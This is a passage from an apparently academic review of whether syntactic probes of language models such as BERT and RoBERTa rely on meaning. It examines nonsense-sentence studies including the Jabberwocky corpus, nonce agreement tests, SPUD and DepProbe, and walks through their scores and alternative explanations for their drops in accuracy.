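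The parser takes two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its fine-grained part of speech, such as "plural noun" or "past-tense verb". Kasai and Frank trained it on the Penn Treebank. At test time they replaced word vectors with zeros, either for content words only (nouns, adjectives, adverbs, numbers and most verbs) or for all words. The parser always kept the correct parts of speech. The table gives its LAS (right head and right label):

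| Training | No words blanked | Content words blanked | All words blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 82.1 | 39.1 |
| Parts of speech only | 85.4 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| 20% of all words hidden at random | 92.6 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| 75% of content words hidden at random | 92.1 | 90.7 | 34.0 |

When all words were blanked, the ordinary parser did far worse than a parser trained without words, which scored 85.4 using only parts of speech. The ordinary parser still had the parts of speech but had not learned to parse from them alone. Hiding words at random during training, a technique known as word dropout, largely solved the problem and barely lowered the score on normal text.

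The ordinary parser dropped 10.2 points when it lost only the content words, but a parser trained without most of its content words dropped just 1.4 points (last row). Most of the 10.2-point drop therefore comes from how the ordinary parser was trained, and only a small part comes from losing information that only content words can provide. The same could be true of a probe trained only on ordinary sentences.

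Kasai and Frank also warn that a sentence whose content words are nonsense may have more than one correct parse. "I plidded the snarb with glorks" has two, and if the treebank lists only one, the other is scored as an error. They therefore do not treat a drop in accuracy as meaningful by itself, but compare it with the score of a parser trained for the same conditions.

They also tried replacing words with random real words of the same part of speech. This can violate the grammatical requirements of the new words, as in "it stays the shuttle", where a verb that takes no object has one. A parser trained with 20% of words hidden identified direct objects less accurately in such sentences than in sentences with blanks.

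### The Jabberwocky corpus

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell adapted the method to probes. They needed pseudowords, strings that look like English words but have no meaning, and took them from a subset of the ARC Nonword Database that Kharkwal had filtered and checked by hand for plausibility. Rastle, Harrington and Coltheart built the database for psychologists, using a model of the sound and spelling patterns of one-syllable English words, and described it in *358,534 Nonwords*.

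They then added regular English endings with hand-written rules, which gave 1,361 word types. One type can have several grammatical functions. A type ending in *-s*, for example, may be a plural noun or a third-person singular verb. Counting each function separately gives 2,377 forms.

The sentences come from the test portion of the English Web Treebank. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell replaced each word with a random pseudoword of the same fine-grained part of speech, wherever one was available. For example, they replaced plural nouns only with plural pseudo-nouns, and comparative adjectives only with comparative pseudo-adjectives. They left words like "the", "your" and "with" unchanged.

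Hall Maudslay and Cotterell illustrate this with the sentence "I enjoyed your presentations very much", which becomes "I povicated your briticists very much". The correct tree still has the same five links: I–povicated, povicated–briticists, your–briticists, povicated–much and very–much. An English speaker can work them out from the word order, the endings and the remaining real words. The example does not quite match the procedure, since "povicated" has four syllables and the past tense is not on the paper's list of verb forms to replace.

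The two versions of the test set have the same trees and differ only in their words, so any change in a probe's score must come from the substitution. But annotators used meaning to decide on some of those trees. If the treebank contained "I washed the shirt with soap", attaching "with soap" to the verb would still be the only correct answer in the Jabberwocky version. Even a perfect syntactic probe could lose some points on that version.

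### Models and baselines

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained their probes on 9,444 ordinary sentences from the English Web Treebank and tested them on both versions of 1,398 others. They reasoned that a probe that really extracts syntax should do equally well on both.

They probed 24-layer versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a masked model with BERT's design and a revised training procedure. For each model they tried every fourth layer and kept the one with the lowest loss on a separate set of sentences. They scored the structural probe on DSpr and the perceptron probe on UUAS.

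Four baselines show what a probe can achieve without context:

- **Layer 0** consists of each model's own starting vectors.
- **FastText plus position** joins a fixed vector for each word to BERT's vector for its position. FastText builds word vectors partly from fragments of spelling, so it can produce one even for a pseudoword.
- **Path** is the linear chain.
- **Majority** gives every sentence of the same length the same tree. It counts how often each pair of positions is linked in the training sentences of that length, then picks the tree whose links have the highest total count. For sentences of more than 40 words, which are rare, it uses the chain.

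Path and Majority do not use the words, so their scores are the same on both versions of the test set. In "I povicated your briticists very much", Path gets three of the five links right, just as it does in the original sentence.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say that none of these baselines contains any syntax in the linguist's sense. That is debatable for Majority, which uses annotated trees to learn where links tend to fall in English sentences. But Majority has no information about the structure of any particular sentence, so a probe has to outperform it to show that it has found such structure.

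### The scores on nonsense

Every probe did worse on the Jabberwocky sentences. With the perceptron probe, the three models lost 15.4 UUAS points on average. All three still beat the baselines, and BERT was 20.4 points ahead of FastText plus position. BERT's vectors therefore gave the probe a good deal of structural information that word forms and positions do not supply.

The results are worse with the structural probe. On ordinary sentences, BERT's DSpr was 0.078 higher than Majority's, but on Jabberwocky sentences it was only 0.037 higher. RoBERTa's lead fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly less than Path's 0.584.

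Hall Maudslay and Cotterell describe these changes as reductions of 53% for BERT and 77% for RoBERTa. The percentages measure how much each model's lead over Majority shrank, not how much its score fell. Majority's score is the same on both versions, so BERT's DSpr fell by the same amount as its lead, 0.078 − 0.037 = 0.041. GPT-2's 0.580 was below Majority, so Majority scored more than 0.580 and BERT, which led it by 0.078 on ordinary sentences, scored more than 0.658 on them. BERT therefore lost at most about 6% of its score, and by the same calculation RoBERTa lost at most about 9%.

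The lead is the better measure of what a model's vectors add to a guess based on sentence length. But the percentage lost depends heavily on the baseline, and a weaker baseline always makes the same fall look smaller. If Majority had scored 0.03 higher, BERT's lead would have gone from 0.048 to 0.007, and the same fall of 0.041 would be a loss of 85%.

The GPT-2 result needs particular caution because it comes from one probe and one metric, and GPT-2 stayed ahead of the baselines on the perceptron probe. The way split words were represented may also have put GPT-2 at a disadvantage. When a model splits a word into pieces, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell use the vector of the first piece, whereas Hewitt and Manning average all of them. Attention in GPT-2 reaches only backwards, so the vector for the first piece of "briticists" cannot contain anything about the plural ending if that ending is in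 a later piece. Common English words usually stay whole, but pseudowords are likely to be split, so the probe may have missed some of the endings that identify nouns and verbs. BERT and RoBERTa are less affected because their attention reaches in both directions.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude from the lower scores that probes rely partly on semantic information. This conclusion depends on the substitution removing only meaning, but pseudowords are also unfamiliar to the models. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) instead used nonsense sentences made of real words and found that probes kept most, but not all, of their performance.

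A 2025 result also suggests that probes may depend less on meaning than the Jabberwocky scores imply. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón and colleagues compared probe accuracy with the surprisal of the linked words. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives a word in its context, so an unexpected word has high surprisal. In the English Web Treebank, surprisal made little or no difference to accuracy. In constructed sentences, accuracy rose slightly with the surprisal of the head and fell slightly with that of the dependent. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore expect probes to be more accurate on nonsense than on long or deeply nested links.

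This is only indirect evidence, because they did not test the probes on nonsense. Surprisal measures how predictable a word was, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell worry that probes use how well two words fit together, and an unexpected word can still fit. Few readers of "I bought the shirt with" would predict "pockets", but once the word appears, its meaning connects it to "shirt".

### How much syntax a bare tree contains

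Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also object that the two probes recover neither the directions nor the labels in the trees that dependency grammarians draw. This objection would hold even if the probes scored almost perfectly on nonsense sentences.

They measure the difference by counting trees. By Cayley's formula, *n* words can form

*n*<sup>*n*−2</sup>

different trees without directions or labels. For five words this is 5³, or 125. To add directions, one chooses a root, since all links then point away from it, and there are *n* words to choose from. Each of the *n* − 1 links also needs one of *k* labels. The number of trees with directions and labels is therefore

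*n* · *n*<sup>*n*−2</sup> · *k*<sup>*n*−1</sup>

Universal Dependencies has 36 labels by their count, so five words allow 5 × 125 × 36⁴ = 1,049,760,000 trees.

Some of the 125 trees are also much more common in English than others, which is why Majority does so well. A probe can improve its score by learning which shapes are frequent. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell think such regularities are harder to exploit when the probe must choose among a billion possibilities.

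The count exaggerates the contrast for longer sentences. Sentences in the English Web Treebank average about 15 words, and 15 words allow about two quadrillion trees without directions or labels. A random one of these trees would contain only about 13% of the correct links. Simple baselines do much better because most links in English are short, not because there are few possible trees. Labels are also easier to guess than the formula suggests. Once a probe has linked an adjective to a noun, the label is almost always *amod*. The objection's strongest point is that a bare tree leaves out who does what to whom, so no score on such trees can measure it.

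Later probes have partly addressed this. The Polar Probe of Diego-Simón and colleagues recovers the directions and labels of dependencies with a linear map. However, its published scores on the English Web Treebank come from ordinary sentences, where meaning can help predict the labels too. For example, if a noun refers to a person and the verb is "eat", the noun is probably the subject.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also criticise summarising a probe's performance in a single number, because mistakes on a few hard links may reveal more than many easy successes. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* avoids this problem by reporting a separate score for each relation, but the scores come from newspaper text, so meaning may still have helped the probe.

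### The call to train on nonsense

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell write that the lower scores may reflect a weakness of the probes, which were trained only on ordinary sentences, rather than a lack of syntax in BERT. A probe that learned to use meaning during training will still depend on it when given Jabberwocky sentences, and may fail to detect grammatical information that is still in the vectors. Kasai and Frank's parsers show how large such an effect can be. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell therefore conclude only that existing probes do not isolate syntax and that researchers should not cite them as evidence about it.

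This is narrower than some of their own wording, such as their statement that earlier work may have overestimated BERT's syntactic abilities. The experiment supports that statement only in that part of the earlier scores may have come from meaning. It cannot show how much syntax BERT represents, because the drop could come from the probes' training, the model's vectors, or both.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell call for training probes, not just testing them, on sentences without semantic cues. If a probe trained on Jabberwocky sentences did as well on them as an ordinary probe does on ordinary text, the original drop would have come from the probe's training. If it still did worse, the more likely cause would be the missing meaning or the models' difficulty with pseudowords. They did not run this experiment because it would have required more pseudowords than they had. They suggest that others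 build artificial treebanks for training probes, designed to minimise both semantic cues and misleading statistical patterns.

Researchers have not made this standard practice. In 2025, *Derivational Probing* still relied on ordinary sentences and recommended Jabberwocky sentences for future work.

*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) does use matched training and test data, but for whole language models rather than probes. It trains one model on natural language and another on a Jabberwocky version of the same text, tests each on its own kind of text, and compares their losses. A small difference suggests that a model relies more on structure and less on which words occur together. The difference was smaller when models first trained on MP-STRUCT, artificial data with explicit cues to structural roles, than when they first trained on a strong alternative without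 such cues. The experiment measures how well models predict words, so it doesn't show whether a probe trained on nonsense would find the same trees in BERT.

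## The case that most of the structure survives without meaning

Pseudowords are unfamiliar to a model as well as meaningless, so other researchers build nonsense from real words instead. Words like "shuttle" and "honesty" appear many times in a model's training data, and the model has learned how each is used in a sentence. Combining such words absurdly should therefore remove the fit between their meanings but leave their grammar intact. Probes keep most of their accuracy on these sentences, which are called nonce sentences.

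### Agreement in nonce sentences

The use of nonsense sentences is older than the structural probe and began with tests of subject-verb agreement. A model that gives "thinks" a higher probability than "think" after "the girl you met yesterday through her friends" might be using the structure of the sentence, or it might just be using which nouns tend to occur with which verbs. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", for example, a model could favour the plural verb because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't.

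To remove clues from meaning, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, replaced every content word in a set of treebank sentences with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. They kept function words such as "the" and "for". For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model passed this example if it gave "finds" a higher probability than "find". In every test sentence, at least three words separated the two words that had to agree.

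They trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on Wikipedia text in four languages and then tested them. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The last row gives the score on nonce sentences for always choosing the more frequent form.

| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| Nonce sentences | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
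| More frequent form, nonce | 54.1 | 42.5 | 63.1 | 54.0 |

Italian speakers took the same test, and their accuracy fell from 94.5% to 88.4%, almost as much as the network's. Some of the nonce sentences have a second reading, a problem that Kasai and Frank later raised for parsers. For example, one Italian phrase meant "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", and both the people and the network favored the reading in which "pedestrian" modifies "rules", which counted as an error.

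The English average is weaker evidence than it appears because it comes from 41 original sentences and only two constructions, and accuracy fell on one and rose on the other. It fell from 89.6% to 68.7% when a clause separated the subject from its verb. It rose from 67.5% to 82.5% when the task was to match two verbs joined by a conjunction, because the substitution happened to remove ambiguous words like "need", which can also be a noun.

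Results for BERT were also more mixed. According to Arps and Kallmeyer, *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) found that BERT handled agreement in nonce sentences only when the structure was simple. *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (2022) compared BERT with people and concluded that both rely on meaning, with BERT's performance dropping more than people's without it. These tests all measure a choice between two verb forms, so they don't show how much of a whole tree a probe could recover from the model's vectors.

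### Probing for phrases

Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, extended the method from agreement to constituency trees, which group words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. In Chomsky's sentence, the noun phrase (NP) "colourless green ideas" and the verb phrase (VP) "sleep furiously" together form the sentence (S). Constituency trees contain more groupings than dependency trees. On the Penn Treebank, the constituency trees contain 97% of the word groups in the dependency trees, but the dependency trees contain only 54% of those in the constituency trees.

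They set their probes three tasks:

- **Lowest common ancestor.** Given two words, the probe names the smallest phrase that contains both. For "colourless" and "ideas" the answer is NP, for "sleep" and "furiously" it is VP, and for "green" and "sleep" it is S. There are 28 possible labels.
- **Chunking.** For each word, the probe predicts whether it begins, continues or ends the smallest phrase it belongs to, or forms a phrase by itself. "Colourless" begins a phrase, "green" continues it and "ideas" ends it. A harder version also asks for the type of phrase.
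- **Full tree.** The probe goes through the sentence one pair of neighbouring words at a time. For each pair it predicts the label of the common ancestor and how much higher or lower in the tree this ancestor is than the previous one. From "green–ideas" to "ideas–sleep" the ancestor changes from NP to S, one level up. From there to "sleep–furiously" it changes to VP, one level down. A third prediction marks phrases of a single word, and the three together are enough to rebuild the tree.

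All the probes were linear. For tasks about two words, they received both words' vectors side by side.

To make nonsense sentences, Arps and colleagues recorded each word's dependency context: its part of speech, its relation to its head, and its relations to its own dependents. They then replaced either a third or two thirds of all words with others that occur elsewhere in the same context. In the one-third version, "Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier N.V., the Dutch publishing group" became "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills, each Dutch publishing group". In the two-thirds version, it became "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls, a Dutch snaking group". The procedure also replaced function words, such as "of".

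### Probes trained on nonsense

Arps and colleagues both trained and tested their probes on nonsense, whereas Hall Maudslay and Cotterell only tested theirs on it. A probe trained mostly on absurd word combinations has little opportunity to learn which words usually go together, such as "shirt" and "pocket". The substitute words in the training and test sentences came from separate parts of the treebank.

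The table gives RoBERTa's scores, which are accuracy for the first two tasks and F1 for the full tree. F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases that the probe found.

| Trained on | Tested on | Common ancestor | Chunking with phrase types | Full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 84.4 | 90.7 | 82.6 |
| One third replaced | One third replaced | 78.9 | 86.1 | 77.8 |
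| Two thirds replaced | Two thirds replaced | 73.7 | 81.5 | 72.8 |
| Two thirds replaced | Original | 78.6 | 85.3 | 78.3 |

The last row is the most useful for the dispute about meaning. It shows the result for a probe trained on heavily scrambled sentences and tested on ordinary, grammatical ones. This probe identified the right ancestor 78.6% of the time, compared with 84.4% for a probe trained on ordinary text. The 5.8-point difference is a rough measure of what a probe gains from training on meaningful sentences, though meaning may not account for all of it, since the scrambled training sentences were also less grammatical.

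As a control, Arps and colleagues used a BERT that keeps its trained starting vectors but has random weights in all its layers. On the ancestor task, RoBERTa scored 10.7 points lower on the heavier nonsense than on original text, and the random model scored 9.4 points lower, so RoBERTa's margin over it shrank from 26.5 points to 25.2. Most of RoBERTa's loss is therefore unlikely to come from what it had learned about combining words.

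On chunking with phrase types, however, RoBERTa's margin over the random model shrank from 38.7 to 31.3 points. RoBERTa lost 9.2 points and the random model lost under 2, so the nonsense sentences removed some of what training had added. For full trees, the margin shrank from 31.2 to 28.1 points.

Arps and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower scores on nonsense. The probes may still use meaning, even after training on nonsense, or the substitution may have lowered scores by making some sentences ungrammatical. It did make some ungrammatical, including one that contained "did rejected", although the probe still found the verb phrase in that sentence.

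Arps and colleagues also ranked the neurons, the individual numbers in RoBERTa's vectors, by how much the simpler chunking probe relied on them. Of the top 10% for the probe trained on original text, only 20.7% were also in the top 10% for the probe trained on the heavier nonsense. They suggest that the second probe relied more on syntactic neurons and less on semantic ones. But the two probes trained on nonsense shared only 26.6% of their top neurons, although both should have relied on syntax. Arps and colleagues also found that 20–30% of the neurons are enough for full accuracy, and that it makes little difference which ones are chosen. Because the neurons duplicate so much information, two probes can use different neurons but the same kind of information.

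### A stricter substitution

Earlier nonce sentences were often ungrammatical, like "It stays the shuttle", and Gulordava and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not prevent this. Arps and Kallmeyer designed SPUD (Semantically Perturbed Universal Dependencies) to avoid such errors. SPUD turns a Universal Dependencies treebank into a nonsense treebank with the same trees. They applied it to Arabic, English, French, German and Russian.

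SPUD replaces only nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It first lists the contexts in which each dictionary word occurs in the treebank, using the same three-part definition of context as the 2022 study. To replace a word, it picks another that has occurred in exactly the same context, then looks up the form that matches the original in number, tense and so on. In "the cat chases the mouse", the verb has a subject and an object, so only verbs that occur elsewhere with the same set of dependents can replace it. This should exclude "stay".

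Each language then needs its own corrections. In English, "an apple" has to become "a bicycle", not "an bicycle", so SPUD looks up the next word's first sound in a pronunciation list. French needs a similar rule for *le* and *l'*. French adjectives also have fixed positions (*grande maison*, but *voiture rouge*), so an adjective that precedes its noun can only be replaced by another that does. German adjectives keep their endings. In Russian, the verb determines whether its object is accusative or genitive, and SPUD does not correct the resulting mismatches. Native speakers with linguistic training checked samples in each language over two or three rounds, and Arps and Kallmeyer revised the rules after each round.

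They then asked annotators to judge SPUD sentences alongside sentences made with the 2018 method. The table gives the percentage judged grammatical.

| Language | Sentences | SPUD | 2018 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39 | 78.2 | 35.9 |
| German | 153 | 72.5 | 9.5 |
| French | 30 | 86.7 | 0 |

SPUD is clearly better, but the samples are small and the French figures come from a single annotator. Annotators still judged about a fifth of the English sentences and over a quarter of the German ones ungrammatical, while they almost always accepted the originals. These rates seem to conflict with Arps and Kallmeyer's statement that they are confident errors are rare, but both can be true if a typical bad sentence has one wrong word among many good ones.

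### DepProbe

Arps and Kallmeyer used DepProbe to read trees from the vectors. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) introduced this probe in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*. Like the Polar Probe, it recovers links along with their directions and labels. It uses two separate linear maps.

The first map, B, works much like the structural probe and has 128 output dimensions. The second map, L, looks at one word at a time. It gives a probability to each of 37 relation labels for the link between the word and its head, with "root" as one of the labels:

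*p*(*r*<sub>i</sub> = *l*<sub>k</sub> | *w*<sub>i</sub>) = softmax(L**h**<sub>i</sub>)<sub>k</sub>

Here **h**<sub>i</sub> is the vector of word *w*<sub>i</sub>, *r*<sub>i</sub> is its relation to its head, and *l*<sub>k</sub> is one of the labels. The softmax function turns the scores for the labels into probabilities that add up to 1.

DepProbe starts the tree with the word that L gives the highest probability of being the root, which should be "sleep" in Chomsky's sentence. It then repeatedly takes the unattached word closest to any word in the tree and attaches it to that word. "Ideas" and "furiously" are one link from "sleep", so they attach to it. "Colourless" and "green" are two links from "sleep" but one from "ideas", so they attach to "ideas". Every link points away from the root, and L labels each one.

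A mistake about the root can therefore reverse the direction of links that B found correctly. If L chose "ideas" as the root, the tree would have the same four links, but "sleep" would now depend on "ideas". The UUAS would still be 100%. The UAS, the percentage of words with the right head, would be 60%, since "ideas" and "sleep" would both have the wrong head.

For multilingual BERT, DepProbe's two linear maps have about 127,000 adjustable parameters in total, while the full parser that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used for comparison has 183 million. Across 13 languages, DepProbe reached an average labelled attachment score (LAS) of 60, and the parser reached 88. The two maps therefore recover most of the labelled tree, though much less of it than the parser does.

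### What probes lose on SPUD

Arps and Kallmeyer trained DepProbe on ordinary sentences and tested it on ordinary test sets and nonsense versions of them. They compared multilingual BERT (mBERT) with mGPT, a multilingual autoregressive model. Each cell gives the score on ordinary text, then the points lost on nonsense.

| Language | mBERT labels | mBERT UAS | mBERT LAS | mGPT labels | mGPT UAS | mGPT LAS |
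|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 82.8 (−5.5) | 63.1 (−7.3) | 55.5 (−8.3) | 85.2 (−7.7) | 59.5 (−12.6) | 53.4 (−13.5) |
| English | 87.1 (−2.3) | 74.2 (−3.8) | 67.9 (−4.1) | 82.8 (−5.2) | 58.9 (−5.5) | 52.2 (−6.5) |
| French | 89.3 (−2.0) | 76.0 (−4.4) | 70.4 (−4.3) | 87.5 (−2.8) | 69.6 (−6.2) | 64.0 (−6.7) |
| German | 92.7 (−1.7) | 84.4 (−3.4) | 80.2 (−4.0) | 92.6 (−3.6) | 84.2 (−6.8) | 79.9 (−8.1) |
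| Russian | 88.2 (−1.5) | 75.4 (−3.2) | 69.2 (−3.1) | 88.7 (−3.0) | 75.6 (−5.4) | 69.6 (−6.0) |

In English, mBERT keeps 94% of its LAS and mGPT keeps about 88%. Arabic is the outlier, with mGPT losing a quarter of its LAS. SPUD's only correction to Arabic is removing vowel marks, and the annotators rated no Arabic sentences, so we can't tell how much of that loss comes from bad grammar.

In every row, accuracy drops more for finding the head than for naming the relation. A word's label is often clear from the word alone. An adjective usually modifies a noun, whichever noun it is, and "the" is nearly always a determiner. A probe on mBERT's layer 0, which has no information about context, gets 65.4% of English labels right but only 45.6% of heads. SPUD also preserves this clue, because each substitute has appeared in the same relation elsewhere. To find the head, the probe has to connect two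 particular words, and nonsense disrupts those connections.

The two models differ because mGPT, like GPT-2, cannot attend to later words. Its vector for "colourless" therefore cannot reflect the link to "ideas", whereas mBERT's can. In ordinary text, earlier words may make the coming noun easy to guess, which would partly make up for this, but in nonsense such guesses fail. Arps and Kallmeyer also looked at a small sample of errors and found that the lack of later context could explain many that mGPT made and mBERT did not.

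It is less certain how far the contrast between mBERT and mGPT generalises, because the two models also differ in size, training data and how they split words. The contrast nearly disappears between two English models with twelve layers each. RoBERTa's LAS fell by 4.0 points from 64.0 and GPT-2's by 4.6 from 47.1, and both lost 3.6 points of UAS. GPT-2 was also an exception to the pattern of larger losses on heads than on labels, since it lost more on labels (4.5 points). Arps and Kallmeyer attribute this to its UAS of only 53.1 on ordinary text, which left less room for a drop.

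Dumpala, Arps and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Syntax*, repeated the English test on other kinds of model. RoBERTa's LAS at layer 6 fell from 64.4 on ordinary text to 60.1 on nonsense. The text encoder of FLAVA, which learns from images and captions but also from predicting hidden words, fell from 60.8 to 56.8. CLIP, which learns only to match captions with images, scored just 26.3 on ordinary text and lost about 3 points on nonsense. A small drop therefore doesn't show that a model represents syntax well, because a model that scores poorly on ordinary text can have one too.

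### Does the probe learn syntax independently of meaning?

Arps and Kallmeyer say their results suggest that the probe "indeed learns syntax independently from semantics". If this were literally true, the probe would do as well on grammatical nonsense as on ordinary sentences, but it does worse in every language and with both models. The question is how much of this drop comes from the loss of meaning.

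In English, layer 0's LAS falls from 33.7 to 30.5 on SPUD, almost as many points as mBERT's middle layers lose. The middle layers' lead over layer 0 therefore hardly changes, from 34.2 points to 33.3. In German, the lead grows from 39.4 to 41.5. Nearly all of what mBERT adds by combining words in context seems to remain in nonsense sentences, and the drop in LAS is about what one would expect from disturbing the words alone.

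This doesn't hold for every model. In Dumpala and colleagues' figures, RoBERTa's lead over its own layer 0 shrinks from 30.0 points to 27.3. In Arabic, mGPT's lead over mBERT's layer 0 falls by about a third, from 23.5 points to 15.9. Two drops of the same size could also have different causes.

Ungrammatical sentences make the drop look larger than it should. Arps and Kallmeyer also tried a simpler substitution that matched parts of speech and applied the language rules but ignored dependency context. In English, the LAS was 67.9 on ordinary text, 63.8 on SPUD and 59.2 on the simpler version. The simpler version thus roughly doubled the loss, although both versions break up the usual combinations of words. In German the difference was only 1.2 points. If grammatical errors caused the extra loss in English, the errors that remain in SPUD probably caused some of its 4.1-point loss too.

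Other features of SPUD could instead hide a reliance on meaning. It replaces only 59% of English verbs, compared with between 83% and 86% of each other kind of content word, because many verbs have a set of dependents that no other verb in the data shares. On average, 62% of each text stays unchanged, counting function words and punctuation. A noun that replaces a subject has also been a subject elsewhere, so if subjects tend to be people and objects tend to be things, much of that tendency remains in the nonsense, and a probe could use it to guess who does what.

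Some SPUD sentences make sense. For example, SPUD turned "Can you cover for me today?" into "Can you go for me tomorrow?", and it also produced "Talked to Emily and the viewer yesterday". These are extreme cases, taken from a list of sentences to which the models assigned a higher probability than the originals. The great majority of SPUD sentences are less probable than the originals, but improbable sentences can make sense too. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) asked people to rate 200 strange sentences from five existing collections, such as "The thunderstorm runs the portrait". The raters marked only 45.5% as purely nonsensical, and 24.5% once a language model had supplied a context. The raters often disagreed, and none of the sentences came from SPUD, but many sentences made by swapping real words probably also make sense, at least in some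 context.

The figures therefore support the claim that DepProbe can find most of the links it finds in ordinary text without the usual fit between content words. This is a weaker claim than independence from meaning. Results from the probes trained on nonsense in 2022 support the same claim, and they avoid the objection that the probe was fitted to meaningful sentences.

Newer models show a similar pattern on a simpler task. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to tell ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On sentences that linguists had judged, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones better than the models' own probabilities did. On pairs of grammatical sentences that differed in plausibility, it did worse than those probabilities.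 We would expect these results if the probe responds more to grammar than to meaning. But it gives each sentence a single score, so it can't show whether the links inside the sentence are equally independent of meaning.

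## What a lower score on nonsense shows

Probes trained on ordinary text recover fewer links in nonsense sentences, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell took this as evidence that the probes use meaning. But the drop has at least three other possible causes. The model may produce vectors that encode the tree less clearly when the input is strange. The vectors may encode the tree just as clearly but differ from those the probe was trained on. Or the nonsense sentences may be ungrammatical, so that no tree fits them well.

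These causes can operate together, but they lead to different predictions:

| Possible cause | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| The probe used meaning | The losses fall mainly on links that meaning decides, such as "washed … with soap". A probe trained on nonsense loses less. |
| The model's vectors are poorer | Retraining the probe doesn't recover the loss. The model also gets worse at grammatical tasks that involve no probe. |
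| The vectors are unlike the probe's training data | Unusual substitutions cost points even when the sentence still makes sense. A probe trained on nonsense does best on nonsense. |
| The nonsense is ungrammatical | The loss grows with the number of errors and disappears in sentences that speakers accept. |

### Training and testing on nonsense

Researchers can train a probe on ordinary text or on nonsense, and test it on either. Each of the four combinations supports a different inference:

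| | Tested on ordinary text | Tested on nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on ordinary text** | Hewitt and Manning, and most later work. The tree is recoverable, but the probe may be using grammar, meaning or both. | Hall Maudslay and Cotterell; Arps and Kallmeyer; Dumpala and colleagues. The links that the probe still finds don't depend on content words fitting together. The cause of the loss remains open. |
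| **Trained on nonsense** | Arps and colleagues. The probe finds these links in ordinary text using cues that it could learn from nonsense. | Arps and colleagues. A probe can read this much structure with little help from meaning. Any remaining loss has causes other than a habit learned from meaningful text. |

Arps and colleagues trained on nonsense made of real words, so their results leave open how a probe trained on pseudowords would do.

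Arps and colleagues kept the task, the model and the type of probe the same, so we can split the total drop in score into two parts. On the common-ancestor task, training RoBERTa's probe on the heavier nonsense lowered its score on ordinary text by 5.8 points, and testing that same probe on nonsense lowered the score by another 4.9.

Either the use of meaning or the unfamiliarity of the vectors could explain the 5.8-point gap. Unfamiliarity cannot explain the other gap, of 4.9 points, because that probe was trained on nonsense and still did better on ordinary sentences. The corresponding gap for full trees is 5.5 points. Something about the nonsense itself must make it harder. The cause could be poorer vectors, broken grammar, or the absence of semantic cues that the probe had still learned from the third of words left unchanged.

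### Losses that arise in the probe

If unfamiliar vectors are a problem, a probe should also fail on sentences that contain unusual words but still make sense. In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023) replaced up to three words per sentence with near-synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For example, "I loved the atmosphere here and the food is good" became "I loved the aura here and the nutrient is good". They used an automatic parser to select replacements that changed the tree as little as possible. They made several altered versions of each sentence and recorded the one on which the probe did worst.

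Changing two words lowered UUAS by 28 points for one of BERT's middle layers and by 16 for its last layer, averaged over six English corpora. UUAS fell by 24 points for GloVe, an older system that gives each word a single fixed vector. In GloVe, changing one word doesn't affect the vectors of the others. GloVe has no parse of the sentence that could get worse, so most of its drop probably arose in the probe.

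La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the syntactic structures in language models are brittle. Their experiment doesn't establish this for the linear probes that most of the dispute is about. Their main probes were three-layer networks with about ten million parameters, which could learn a good deal of parsing from the treebank themselves. Choosing the worst version of each sentence also inflates the drop in probe performance. Some replacements broke the grammar, as when "Environment Canada spokeswoman" became "surround Canada spokeswoman". The study does show that performance can drop sharply even when much of the meaning survives.

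The control experiments for SPUD, the real-word nonsense treebanks, give similar evidence with a linear probe. Arps and Kallmeyer trained DepProbe on a network with multilingual BERT's design but entirely random weights, which had therefore learned nothing about what words mean. The probe's English LAS on this network was only 25.7, but it still fell by 3.3 points on nonsense, compared with 4.1 for the trained model. In German it fell by 6.2 points, more than the trained model's 4.0.

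A model with random weights still gives each word its own recognisable vector, so the probe can learn from the treebank that a certain word is usually a subject, or usually close to its head. This knowledge is less useful once the words change. The score can therefore drop three or four points even if the language model has no semantic knowledge. This effect may explain less of the trained model's drop, however, because a better probe relies less on such facts about particular words.

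The random choice of words doesn't explain the drops either. Arps and Kallmeyer repeated the experiment with three differently initialised probes and five nonsense versions per language, and the largest standard deviation was 0.35 points.

### How models process nonsense

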